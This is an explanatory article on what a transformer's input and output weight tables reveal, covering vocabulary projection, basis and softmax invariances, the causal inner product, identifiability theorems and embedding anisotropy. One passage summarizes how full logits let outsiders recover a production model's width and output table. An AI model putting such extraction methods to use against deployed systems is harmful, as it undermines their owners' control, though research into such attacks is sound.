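# What a language model's input and output weights can and cannot reveal about its computation

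## How tokens enter and leave a transformer

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The network computes with lists of numbers, so it uses one table to turn text into numbers at the start and another to turn numbers back into text at the end. Each table has one entry for every piece of text in the model's vocabulary. This makes the tables unusually easy to inspect, because anyone can look up the entries for "Paris" and "France" and compare them. The layers in between have no such labels, so researchers use the tables to guess what those layers do. These guesses are sometimes right but can be badly wrong.

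### From text to vectors

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of rarer words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is the fixed list of all tokens. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) retrains GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, from random weights. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and represents each one by a vector (an ordered list) of 768 numbers. A more recent model in *TokEval* (2026), a suite of tests for tokenizers, has about 128,000 tokens and vectors of 1,536 numbers.

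The embedding matrix, W_E, holds these vectors, one row per token. Looking up a token means copying its row. The row is the same wherever the token appears, so "bank" enters the network with the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The layers have to produce any difference in how the model represents the two uses.

The copied row starts the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps at each position in the text. Each layer computes a result from this vector and adds it back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and holds the sum of the original embedding and the layers' outputs so far. Before the first layer, GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position, while many newer models encode position within attention instead.

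### What the layers add

Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Current models normalize the residual stream before each block uses it. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned number. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that an analyst can fold the learned numbers into the next weight matrix. The division is harder to handle because the divisor depends on the whole vector, which changes from one text to the next.

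Attention is how information moves between positions. An attention block contains several heads, which work in parallel. At position i, a head computes a weight a_ij for each position j up to and including i, and adds

Σ_j a_ij x_j W_V W_O

to the stream, where x_j is the normalized state at position j. The product W_OV = W_V W_O is the head's OV circuit, and it determines what the head copies from a position. The weights a_ij come from a separate product, the QK circuit W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ. The head computes a score x_i W_QK x_jᵀ for each position, divides it by a constant, and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. W_QK thus settles where the head looks.

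The feed-forward block processes each position separately. In its basic form it computes g(x W_in) W_out, where g is a nonlinear function that acts on each number individually. Each of these numbers belongs to one neuron, which has an input vector (a column of W_in) and an output vector (a row of W_out). Roughly, the more closely the state matches the input vector, the more of the output vector the neuron adds to the stream.

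Most current models complicate this. Those in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) use the SwiGLU design, which in row vectors reads

[SiLU(x W_gate) ⊙ (x W_up)] W_down

with ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry and SiLU for a smooth nonlinear function. A neuron here has two input vectors and one output vector. Its activation can take either sign, so it can subtract its output vector as well as add it, and the output vector alone does not show which.

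### From vectors back to tokens

How tokens leave a transformer depends on a few vector measures. The dot product a·b multiplies two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. The norm ‖a‖ = √(a·a) is a vector's length. Cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), compares only the directions of two vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

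The unembedding matrix, W_U, has one column per token. After the last layer the model normalizes the residual stream h once more and computes

logits = norm(h) W_U

A token's logit is the dot product of the final state with that token's column. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and sum to one. Cosine similarity, the usual measure for comparing tokens within a table, ignores vector length, but the logit depends on it. Doubling the length of a token's column doubles its logit and leaves every cosine unchanged.

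The final state is a sum, and multiplication by W_U distributes over sums, so an analyst can split each logit into a share from the embedding, a share from each head and a share from each feed-forward block. This split is exact once the scale of the final normalization is fixed. An analyst can also multiply any internal vector of the right width by W_U and list the tokens that score highest and lowest, a method called vocabulary projection. The vector may be a state from the middle of a run or a piece of the weights, such as a neuron's output vector. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to all the attention and feed-forward weights of GPT-2 medium. However, the multiplication returns a ranked list for any vector, including one that doesn't raise or lower those tokens' logits in the model's output.

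Projecting the rows of W_E through W_U gives the direct path, W_E W_U, a table of what the model would output if no layer added anything. Such a model could use only the current token, so it could at best approximate how often each token follows each other one, as Elhage and colleagues point out. They found that in a full model the direct path often helps predict pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". They also warn against taking "unembedding" literally, since there is no reason to expect W_U to be the inverse of W_E.

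### A worked example

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, vectors of width two, and these tables:

| Token | Row of W_E | Column of W_U |
|---|---|---|
| new | (1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| York | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| shoes | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The model has to predict what follows the text "shoes new". It looks up the vector for "new", which is (1, −1). The root mean square of this vector is 1, so RMSNorm without learned parameters leaves it unchanged. With no layers in between, the logits would be 2 for "York", 0 for "shoes" and −1 for "new". Their exponentials are about 7.39, 1.00 and 0.37, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 84% for "York", 11% for "shoes" and 4% for "new".

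Now add one attention head, whose OV circuit has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). It turns the vector for "shoes" into (0, 2) and the vector for "new" into (0, 0). Suppose the head puts all its weight on "shoes". The residual stream becomes (1, −1) + (0, 2) = (1, 1), which normalization again leaves alone:

| State multiplied by W_U | new | York | shoes | Most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding only, (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 0 | York, 84% |
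| Head's contribution, (0, 2) | 0 | −2 | 2 | |
| Final state, (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 2 | shoes, 84% |

The token with the highest logit has changed from "York" to "shoes", although neither table has changed. The middle row is a vocabulary projection of the head's contribution, and adding it to the row above gives the final logits.

The result also depends on the head's attention. If the head puts a fraction a of its attention on "shoes" and the rest on "new", the logits before rescaling are 2 − 2a for "York" and 2a for "shoes". "Shoes" is the top prediction only when a is greater than one half. The QK circuit sets a, so someone who knew only both tables and the OV circuit could not name the top prediction.

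### One table or two

The two tables have the same number of entries, and a designer can avoid storing both by making W_U the transpose of W_E (its rows become columns), which is called weight tying. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) recommended it for recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time. Press and Wolf expected both tables to place similar words close together, because the network should react similarly to synonyms and give similar scores to interchangeable words. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, tying cut their large model from 66 million parameters (learned numbers) to 51 million and lowered its test perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, from 78.4 to 74.3.

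Tying saves a larger share of the parameters in small models than in large ones. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Pythia, a family of open research models, the two tables hold 73% of the parameters at 70 million parameters and about 9% at 2.8 billion. Small models tend to tie their tables, and large models tend not to. Qwen3 models tie them up to 4 billion parameters and untie them from 8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo-2 as untied.

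For small models, tying still looks reasonable for quality as well as size. In *Onóna*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave a 142-million-parameter model a separate output table, which added 39 million parameters and led to slightly worse loss than the tied version. Each version was trained only once, and the losses differed by less than 0.01 nats (the unit of the loss), so the result shows little more than that untying didn't help. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also found tying beneficial when training repeats the same data many times, even though tying reduced the smallest model from 153 million parameters to 102 million.

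A tied matrix serves as both the input table and the output table, and Lopardo and colleagues found that it ends up resembling an output table more than an input table.

In some recent models, a token's identity enters at several points rather than only through W_E. Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* describes how the small Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, give every layer an additional small vector for the current token. E2B has 2.3 billion parameters without its embeddings and 5.1 billion with them. The model in *TokEval* adds learned token vectors inside the attention blocks of alternate layers. DeepSeek V4 replaces the single residual stream with four parallel streams and learned mixing between them.

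### Three grades of evidence

Claims about what a transformer computes rest on evidence of different strength, and it helps to keep three grades apart.

The first is evidence from weights alone, which a researcher gets by multiplying or comparing matrices without running the model on any text. Dar and colleagues stress the advantage that the result does not depend on a choice of inputs. In the worked example, W_E W_U gives "York" after "new", which is correct for the direct path but does not match the full model's prediction after "shoes new". All the weights together determine the output for every input, so the limit is how much of them people can understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports explanations for a large fraction of single weights in models trained to keep most weights at zero. The same is not true of ordinary, dense models.

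The second grade consists of intermediate states read through the weights. The researcher runs the model on a text, takes the residual stream partway through and projects it onto the vocabulary. The logit lens does this by applying the final normalization and W_U. In the example, it would show "York" before the head and "shoes" after it. This method takes the actual text into account, but it is still observational.

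Interventions are the third grade. The researcher changes an internal value or a weight and observes the effect on the output. In the example, setting the head's contribution to zero brings "York" back to 84%, which establishes that the head was responsible for "shoes" on this text.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of a model that refuses some requests to explain which claims observation and intervention each support. If a layer's activations predict refusal, a researcher may conclude that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim a causal effect under the conditions tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

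Observing a model's internals can suggest an explanation that intervening on them does not support. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz et al., 2026) studies models that reason in a series of internal vectors instead of written steps. One of them, Coconut, solves puzzles about paths through a graph. As it produced more of these vectors, its probabilities shifted towards the nodes that lead to the target, which earlier researchers had interpreted as a step-by-step search. But removing all the vectors lowered accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.8%. Because a network can have more than one route to an answer, Aswal and colleagues also inserted the vectors from the original puzzle into a run on a different one. This recovered essentially none of the original output.

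On arithmetic, by contrast, a second model, CODI, had internal vectors that decoded through the output table into correct intermediate results, and removing those vectors cut its accuracy from 41.8% to 25.6%. But a control model without CODI's recurrent mechanism produced such matches more often than CODI did. A readable pattern therefore accompanied a real effect on arithmetic and almost none on the other task, and the readout could not reliably distinguish the two cases.

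Interventions take a lot of computation, and each covers only the prompts that someone tried, whereas projecting a weight or a state takes one matrix multiplication. How far projections can replace interventions depends on how well the weights alone, and intermediate states read through those weights, predict the results of an intervention.

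## What the mathematics fixes and what it leaves free

Two models can have different input and output weights, W_E and W_U, and still assign the same probabilities to every text. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, derive from this a condition on claims about a model's internals. A quantity is a property of the model, and not just of its parameters, only if rewriting the weights without changing the function they compute leaves it the same. Algebra is enough to work out which properties of W_E and W_U meet this condition.

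### Changing the basis

Suppose a transformer of width d has no normalization, and let A be any invertible d × d matrix. We multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by A on the right, so W_E becomes W_E A, W_O becomes W_O A and W_out becomes W_out A. Position vectors, if the model adds any, change in the same way. We then multiply every matrix that reads from the stream (W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_in and W_U) by A⁻¹ on the left.

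Each position now starts with the vector xA instead of x. A head's score for positions i and j is

(x_i A)(A⁻¹ W_Q)(A⁻¹ W_K)ᵀ(x_j A)ᵀ = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ

The attention score is unchanged, so the head attends to the same positions as before. The head adds Σ_j a_ij (x_j A)(A⁻¹ W_V)(W_O A), which is its old contribution times A. The neurons in the feed-forward block receive xAA⁻¹W_in = xW_in, so their activations are unchanged and the block's output is the old one times A. The same holds in every layer, so the final logits are hAA⁻¹W_U = hW_U, the same as before.

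In the three-token example, with normalization left out, let A double the second coordinate:

| Token | Row of W_E | Row of W_E A | Column of W_U | Column of A⁻¹W_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new | (1, −1) | (1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| York | (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) | (1, −1) | (1, −0.5) |
| shoes | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |

The direct path still gives logits of −1, 2 and 0 after "new". But the cosine between "new" and "shoes" in the input table has changed from 0 to −0.6, and the cosine between "York" and "shoes" in the output table from 0 to 0.6. The cosine between the rows for "new" and "York" is still −1, because opposite vectors stay opposite under any linear map.

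A can send any d linearly independent vectors to any other d linearly independent vectors, but that choice determines where it sends every other vector in the table. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, one could therefore choose the angles between the vectors of 768 tokens almost freely, but not between those of all 50,257.

A change of basis A preserves the products in which A and A⁻¹ cancel: W_E W_U, W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ, W_E W_OV W_U, W_E W_in and W_out W_U. It also preserves linear relations between rows. If the row for "queen" were exactly "king" minus "man" plus "woman", it would remain so.

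A neuron adds its output vector to the stream, so projecting that vector onto the vocabulary through W_U gives a result that does not depend on the basis. The neuron uses its input vector to read from the stream, so that vector's product with W_E is independent of the basis, but its projection through W_U depends on A. This difference holds even though the two vectors have the same length and look alike in storage. Yao and colleagues draw the same distinction between a steering vector, which a researcher adds to a state, and the weights of a linear probe, which a researcher multiplies with a state.

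### What normalization adds

RMSNorm removes most of this freedom. The root mean square by which it divides a state is ‖x‖/√d, so the argument above works only if multiplying by A leaves the length of every vector alone. The matrices that do this satisfy AAᵀ = I, and they are the rotations and reflections. For two rows e₁ and e₂ of W_E, the new dot product is then

(e₁A)(e₂A)ᵀ = e₁AAᵀe₂ᵀ = e₁e₂ᵀ

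and the same goes for the columns of W_U. Dot products within each table become properties of the model. One small freedom is left over: doubling W_E together with W_O and W_out in every layer has no effect, since the normalization divides the factor out again (apart from a tiny constant that implementations add to the divisor). So the dot products within W_E are fixed up to one common factor, and the cosines are fixed completely.

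All this assumes that the analyst has folded the normalization's learned multipliers, or gains, into the next matrix. Doubling one of the final gains and halving the matching row of W_U leaves every logit unchanged, but it changes the cosines between the stored columns of W_U. The cosines between the raw columns of a downloaded model are therefore partly arbitrary, while this rescaling doesn't affect the folded columns.

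Weight tying also restricts A, even without normalization. W_U remains the transpose of W_E only if A⁻¹ equals Aᵀ, which again leaves only rotations and reflections.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes a vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). If every block and the output read the stream through LayerNorm, one can therefore add 5 to every entry of one token's row in W_E, and a different number to every entry of another's, without changing any output. For example, the rows (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) have cosine 0. Adding 5 to every entry gives (6, 4, 5) and (6, 6, 3), which have cosine 0.95, but LayerNorm maps each row to the same vector as before. One can also add a constant to every entry of a folded column of W_U, because the state it multiplies sums to zero before LayerNorm's learned offset, and that offset only adds a fixed amount to each token's logit. Subtracting from each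 row of W_E and each folded column of W_U the mean of its entries removes this freedom, and should be done before comparing vectors. The only freedom left is rotation and reflection in the remaining d − 1 dimensions.

Normalizing the stream doesn't fix the coordinates of the vectors inside an attention head. In ordinary dot-product attention, replacing W_Q with W_QΛ and W_K with W_KΛ⁻ᵀ leaves the product W_QK unchanged for any invertible Λ, so the angle between two keys of one head is arbitrary. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys based on their cosine similarity to one another. KeyDiff can discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues dispute that these cosines explain why the method works, but not that it works in practice.

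One can object that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the angles are facts about that set. Yao and colleagues accept this but argue that anyone who wants to claim more must show that the angles are stable across training runs, which researchers rarely do.

### A shift that the softmax cancels

The output table has a further freedom that no normalization of the stream removes. Add the same vector v to every column of W_U. Each logit then rises by norm(h)·v, an amount that varies with the context but is the same for all tokens. The softmax divides it out:

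e^(z_t + c) / Σ_s e^(z_s + c) = e^(z_t) / Σ_s e^(z_s)

Suppose two tokens have the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), with cosine 0. Adding (10, 10) to each gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine is 220/221, or about 0.995. For a final state of (3, 1), the logits change from 3 and 1 to 43 and 41, but the probabilities remain 88% and 12%.

Subtracting the average column is an obvious way to settle on one version. In this example it leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), with cosine −1. The same two-token model can therefore have a cosine of 0, 0.995 or −1 between its output vectors. Subtracting the average is less drastic for real vocabularies, which are much larger, but trained models can have a sizeable common offset, as GPT-Neo does.

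The differences between columns don't depend on the offset, and neither do the distances:

| Quantity | Any invertible A, no normalization | Rotation or reflection, with RMSNorm | One vector added to all columns of W_U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of tokens in each row of W_E W_U | same | same | same |
| W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ | same | same | same |
| Cosines between rows of W_E | change | same | same |
| Cosines between columns of W_U | change | same | change |
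| Distances between columns of W_U | change | same | same |

### Cosines that training does not determine

The same problem arises in simpler models. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) analyzes it for recommender systems that predict which items a user will choose. The data form a matrix X with one row per user and one column per item. The model approximates X by XFGᵀ, where F and G are tables with one row per item. For any invertible diagonal matrix D, replacing F with FD and G with GD⁻¹ gives the same predictions.

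Whether training settles on one D depends on the penalty that keeps the weights small. If the penalty applies to the product FGᵀ, every D is equally good. In the special case where each table has as many columns as there are items, one choice of D gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0, while another gives ordinary graded similarities. If the penalty applies to each table separately, the solution is unique up to rotation, and since rotation doesn't change cosines, the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, the pattern of cosines differed greatly between reasonable rescalings.

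*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from training objectives that leave the angles unconstrained, not from the cosine. Steck and colleagues largely agree, and suggest training on cosine similarity directly as one remedy. In transformers, the unfolded gains before W_U are an exact counterpart of their diagonal matrix.

These freedoms affect how to interpret *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026), which uses the cosines between rows of W_E to estimate how many distinguishable directions a model has room for. The estimate depends on the allowed overlap between unrelated tokens, which Guha sets at the mean of all pairwise cosines plus two standard deviations. Across dozens of open models, this value is above 0.2 in one group and below 0.1 in the other. In the first group, the average cosine is typically between 0.1 and 0.9, and Guha concludes that these models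 don't keep their token vectors nearly at right angles. But nearly all of these models use the same table for input and output. An offset shared by all the token vectors would also raise the average cosine, and the softmax cancels such an offset on the output side. Repeating the measurement after subtracting the average vector would help tell the two explanations apart.

### The causal inner product

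Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that, given the basis change and the softmax shift, there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary angles in the output table to carry meaning. They propose replacing the ordinary dot product with an inner product (a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles) chosen to respect concepts.

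A concept is something that can vary between two output words, such as male and female in "king" and "queen". Its direction is the direction shared by the differences between the word vectors in such pairs. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and language can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", but English-to-French and English-to-Russian cannot. A causal inner product is one that puts the directions of any two causally separable concepts at right angles.

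Finding it directly would require the directions of a great many concepts, so Park and colleagues derive a formula from further assumptions. They assume that a causal inner product exists, and that there are d mutually separable concepts whose directions span the whole space. They also assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept carries no information about the value of a separable one. Even then d numbers remain free. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing them and set them all to 1. The result, for two directions a and b in the output table, is

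⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C⁻¹ b

where C is the covariance matrix of the columns of W_U, with every token counted once. Using this inner product amounts to whitening the table, that is, rescaling it until the columns vary equally in all directions.

The formula removes the arbitrariness. Adding the same offset to every vector doesn't change their covariance. Under a change of basis, a becomes A⁻¹a, b becomes A⁻¹b and C⁻¹ becomes AᵀC⁻¹A, so the A's cancel. This doesn't establish whether the resulting angles mean anything.

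Park and colleagues tested it on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and 27 concepts. For 26 of the concepts, word pairs lined up with the concept's direction better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation of a thing to its parts. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, but related ones, such as different verb forms, were not. Park and colleagues also used the formula to build a vector that should change only gender, and added it to the final state after "Long live the". With the largest multiple of the vector, "queen" was the top prediction and "king" had left the top five. However, adding a vector v after the final normalization changes the logits by exactly vW_U, so the experiment supports a claim about the output table and leaves open what the layers do. They say they don't address intermediate layers.

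The near-orthogonality is weaker evidence than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests of a follow-up paper, which had applied the same inner product to categories such as mammals and animals in Gemma-2B. Made-up categories of unrelated words ("toaster", "penguin", "jelly") also came out orthogonal, and so did concepts in a random, untrained output table. The projections of words for joy onto the sadness direction were spread around zero rather than consistently negative. Golechha and colleagues explain that whitening pushes all token vectors towards right angles to one another, and that random vectors in d dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. Their cosines typically deviate from 0 by about 1/√d, which is 0.036 at a width of 768.

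The causal inner product thus gives every model a well-defined set of angles, but we should expect right angles between concepts even if the model had learned nothing. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) still builds on this inner product.

### The rank limit on logits

Some facts about W_U do constrain the whole model. If we stack the normalized final states of N contexts as the rows of a matrix H, the logits for those contexts are HW_U, which has N rows and one column per token. Since H has only d columns, the rank of HW_U (the number of independent directions among its rows) is at most d, however many contexts there are and whatever the layers compute. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, so the 50,257 logits at each position can vary in at most 768 independent directions.

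In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang and colleagues (2017) showed what this means for language modelling, using the matrix of true log-probabilities for every next token in every context. As *Sigsoftmax* (2018) restates the theorem, a model of width d must get the distribution wrong in at least one context if the rank of that matrix is greater than d + 1. The extra 1 is there because softmax makes log-probabilities differ from logits by a constant for each context. Nobody can measure the rank for real language, but Yang and colleagues argued that it is high, and a model they designed to escape the limit did better on the standard tests of the time.

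RMSNorm tightens the constraint further, because it places every final state on a sphere. In the three-token example that sphere is a circle, with a² + b² = 2 for a state (a, b), and the logits are −a for "new", a − b for "York" and a + b for "shoes". The probability of "new" peaks at 89%, when a = −√2 and b = 0, and no choice of layers can raise it further. Some output weights even prevent a token from ever being the single most probable. For example, a fourth token with the column (1, 0), halfway between those of "York" and "shoes", would always have a logit halfway between theirs, so its logit could never exceed both.

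The same limit lets outsiders learn about W_U from a model's outputs. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) showed that full logits are enough to recover a model's width, and its output table up to an unknown invertible matrix. This recovery alone reveals none of the cosines. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) refines the method using the final normalization. States on a sphere produce logits on an ellipsoid, and fitting that ellipsoid reduces the unknown matrix to an orthogonal one, which preserves the cosines. The basis-change argument leaves the same freedom, an invertible matrix without normalization and an orthogonal one with it.

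### What equal outputs imply

One can also ask the question in reverse. If two models give the same probabilities in every context, how alike must they be inside?

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, gave an answer for the final state, with a short proof. Write h(x) for a model's normalized final state in context x and u_a for the output column of token a. The softmax implies that

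h(x)(u_a − u_b) = log [P(a | x) / P(b | x)]

A second model with the same probabilities has the same right-hand side, so h(x)(u_a − u_b) = h′(x)(u′_a − u′_b). Now choose d pairs of tokens and collect the differences as the columns of two square matrices, S and S′. Then h(x)S = h′(x)S′. If S and S′ are invertible,

h(x) = h′(x) S′S⁻¹

The matrix S′S⁻¹ is the same for every context, so the two models' final states are linear transformations of each other. A similar argument covers the output columns. The final states and output columns can therefore differ only by the basis change and the shift, provided that the models have the same width and enough variety among their token vectors and states. The variety requirement, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition, is usually easy to meet when the vocabulary is many times larger than the width.

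They compared the four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were more linearly similar across models than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem but does not really test it, because the four models differ in width and in their predictions. The similarity measure, SVCCA, also first discards low-variance directions, and Yao and colleagues point out that this step is not invariant under the linear maps the theorem allows.

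*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal width. Two models with equal probabilities must then agree, up to an invertible linear map, only on the parts of their final states and output columns that contribute to the dot products. The remaining parts can differ in any way, even nonlinearly. For example, when a model uses LayerNorm without its learned offset, the part of an output column along (1, 1, …, 1) does not affect any logit.

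Marconato and colleagues used this to ask which familiar patterns in the tables every equivalent model must share. For example, the difference between the columns for "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part that affects the logits, the two differences are parallel exactly when, in every context, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is a fixed multiple of the log ratio for "lucky" and "luckiest". A pattern of this kind holds in all equivalent models or in none. Parallels that depend on the remaining part can hold in one model and not in another.

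Trained models never match exactly, and the guarantee can fail when they match only approximately. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence, the usual measure of the gap between two distributions, even though no linear map relates their final states. In their construction, all output columns have the same length ρ, and each state is closest in angle to one token's column. The second model assigns the same columns to different tokens and moves each state to keep its angle to the top token's column. Both models have the same top token but give the other tokens different probabilities. As ρ grows, those other tokens lose nearly all their probability, so the differences add almost nothing to the divergence. When Nielsen and colleagues raised ρ from 3 to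 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the linear correlation between the two sets of states stayed at about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This could well matter for language, where often only a few next tokens are plausible. The experiment on trained networks is less decisive. Two runs of an image classifier reached almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but arranged their classes differently, with trucks between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. However, the divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly equal.

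Nielsen and colleagues also found a stricter measure of distance under which sufficiently close models are guaranteed to have similar final states. It compares log-probabilities, so improbable tokens also count. The guarantee is informative only when the distance is below 1/(2d), or about 0.00065 at a width of 768, and even their two-dimensional image classifiers were not that close. In small synthetic tasks, though, wider networks were closer on this measure and more similar internally.

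### Fixed tables, free layers

None of these results determines the layers between the tables. W_U limits which distributions are possible, and the layers determine which of them each context gets. In the three-token example, one attention head was enough to change the prediction from "York" to "shoes" with both tables fixed. A feed-forward block can add a different vector to each token's embedding, so the final state after "new" can be any point on the circle, including the one that gives "new" its maximum probability of 89%.

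Knowing all of a model's outputs, in addition to its input and output weights, would still not reveal how the layers in between compute them. The identifiability theorems cover only the final state, and Nielsen and colleagues describe extending them to earlier layers as an open problem. Even small networks that learn modular addition can have matching input and output tables but use different algorithms in between.

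## What the two tables look like in trained models

Anyone with a model's weights can measure how long its token vectors are, how similar their directions are, and which tokens lie closest together. An offset shared by all the vectors can distort each measurement, so researchers have to account for it first.

### The offset in GPT-Neo

In GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with tied tables, the average cosine between two token vectors is about 0.93. In GPT-2 small, which is also tied and about the same size, the average is 0.225. Taken at face value, GPT-Neo's high average suggests that its token vectors all lie in a narrow cone, a pattern called anisotropy, and that the model represents "Paris" and "shoes" as near-synonyms.

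But GPT-Neo's token vectors have an average length of 11.4, and the average of all these vectors has a length of 11. Each one is therefore a long shared vector plus a short individual part. For vectors of roughly equal length, the average cosine over all pairs is about

(length of the average vector / average length)² = (11 / 11.4)² ≈ 0.93

so the shared part accounts for the whole figure. Subtracting the average vector brings the mean cosine down to 0.0024. Individual pairs still differ in similarity. Ignoring signs, the average cosine after subtraction is 0.18, several times what random vectors would give, and the offset had hidden this variation.

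The softmax cancels an offset in an output table, but GPT-Neo also uses this table for its input, where the offset has an effect. Write each token's vector as m + r, with m shared and r individual, and leave out normalization. In the direct path, the logit of token t after token s is

(m + r_s)·(m + r_t) = m·m + r_s·m + m·r_t + r_s·r_t

The softmax cancels m·m and r_s·m because they are the same for every t. Of the remaining terms, m·r_t doesn't depend on the input token, and it dominates the ranking because m is so long. As a result, projecting GPT-Neo's input vectors through its output table ranks the same token first for every input token.

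### Why the vectors drift together

Researchers did not recognize the offset right away. According to *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), Gao and colleagues described the narrow cone in 2019, and Biś and colleagues showed in 2021 that the vectors spread almost evenly around their own center. Researchers first attributed this geometry to rare and unused tokens, as *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) summarizes. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) traced the offset to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

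Suppose the final state is h and the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with the first token correct. Plain gradient descent moves their output vectors by 0.3h, −0.2h and −0.1h, times the learning rate. These steps always sum to zero, so the average output vector never moves. Most developers use Adam instead, which divides each step by a running measure of how large that weight's recent gradients were. On the first step this makes all the changes equally large, so one vector moves towards h, two move away, and the average moves away. In a real vocabulary, tens of thousands of vectors move away for each one that moves closer. The loss of an untied model doesn't pull the average back, because the softmax cancels any offset shared by all the output vectors. This argument fits GPT-Neo, whose input table is also its output table, but it doesn't explain why the offset in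 GPT-2 small is so much smaller.

The length of the average vector is a poor measure of this effect because the overall scale of W_E is arbitrary. Only the ratio of that length to the typical vector length matters. *Kronecker Embeddings* calls GPT-OSS-120B extremely anisotropic and reports an average vector of length 21.99, more than 60 times that of four of the five other models it examined. But GPT-OSS-120B has an average cosine of only 0.05, while SmolLM2-135M has an average vector of length 2.18 and an average cosine of 0.45.

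Whether tying makes a table more crowded depends on whether one compares it with an untied input table or an untied output table. Guha measured input tables and found high cosines almost entirely in tied models. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that tied tables in small models of the OLMo type had lower cosines than untied output tables, which averaged 0.91, 0.79 and 0.66 at three sizes. These results are compatible because untied input vectors stay close to right angles to each other, while untied output vectors come to point in similar directions. Tying isn't the only cause of high cosines, since Guha's threshold for tolerated overlap is 0.40 for Gemma 2 9B but 0.09 for Gemma 2 27B, and both models are tied.

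### Vector length and token frequency

A token's vector length usually depends on how common the token is, but the relation differs between models. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's count in web text and the variance of the entries in its vector. This variance is essentially the vector's squared length, so rarer tokens tended to have longer vectors. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that tokens GPT-2 is less likely to generate tend to have longer output vectors. However, Lopardo and colleagues found that in OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps, output vectors get longer with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then shorter for the most common tokens.

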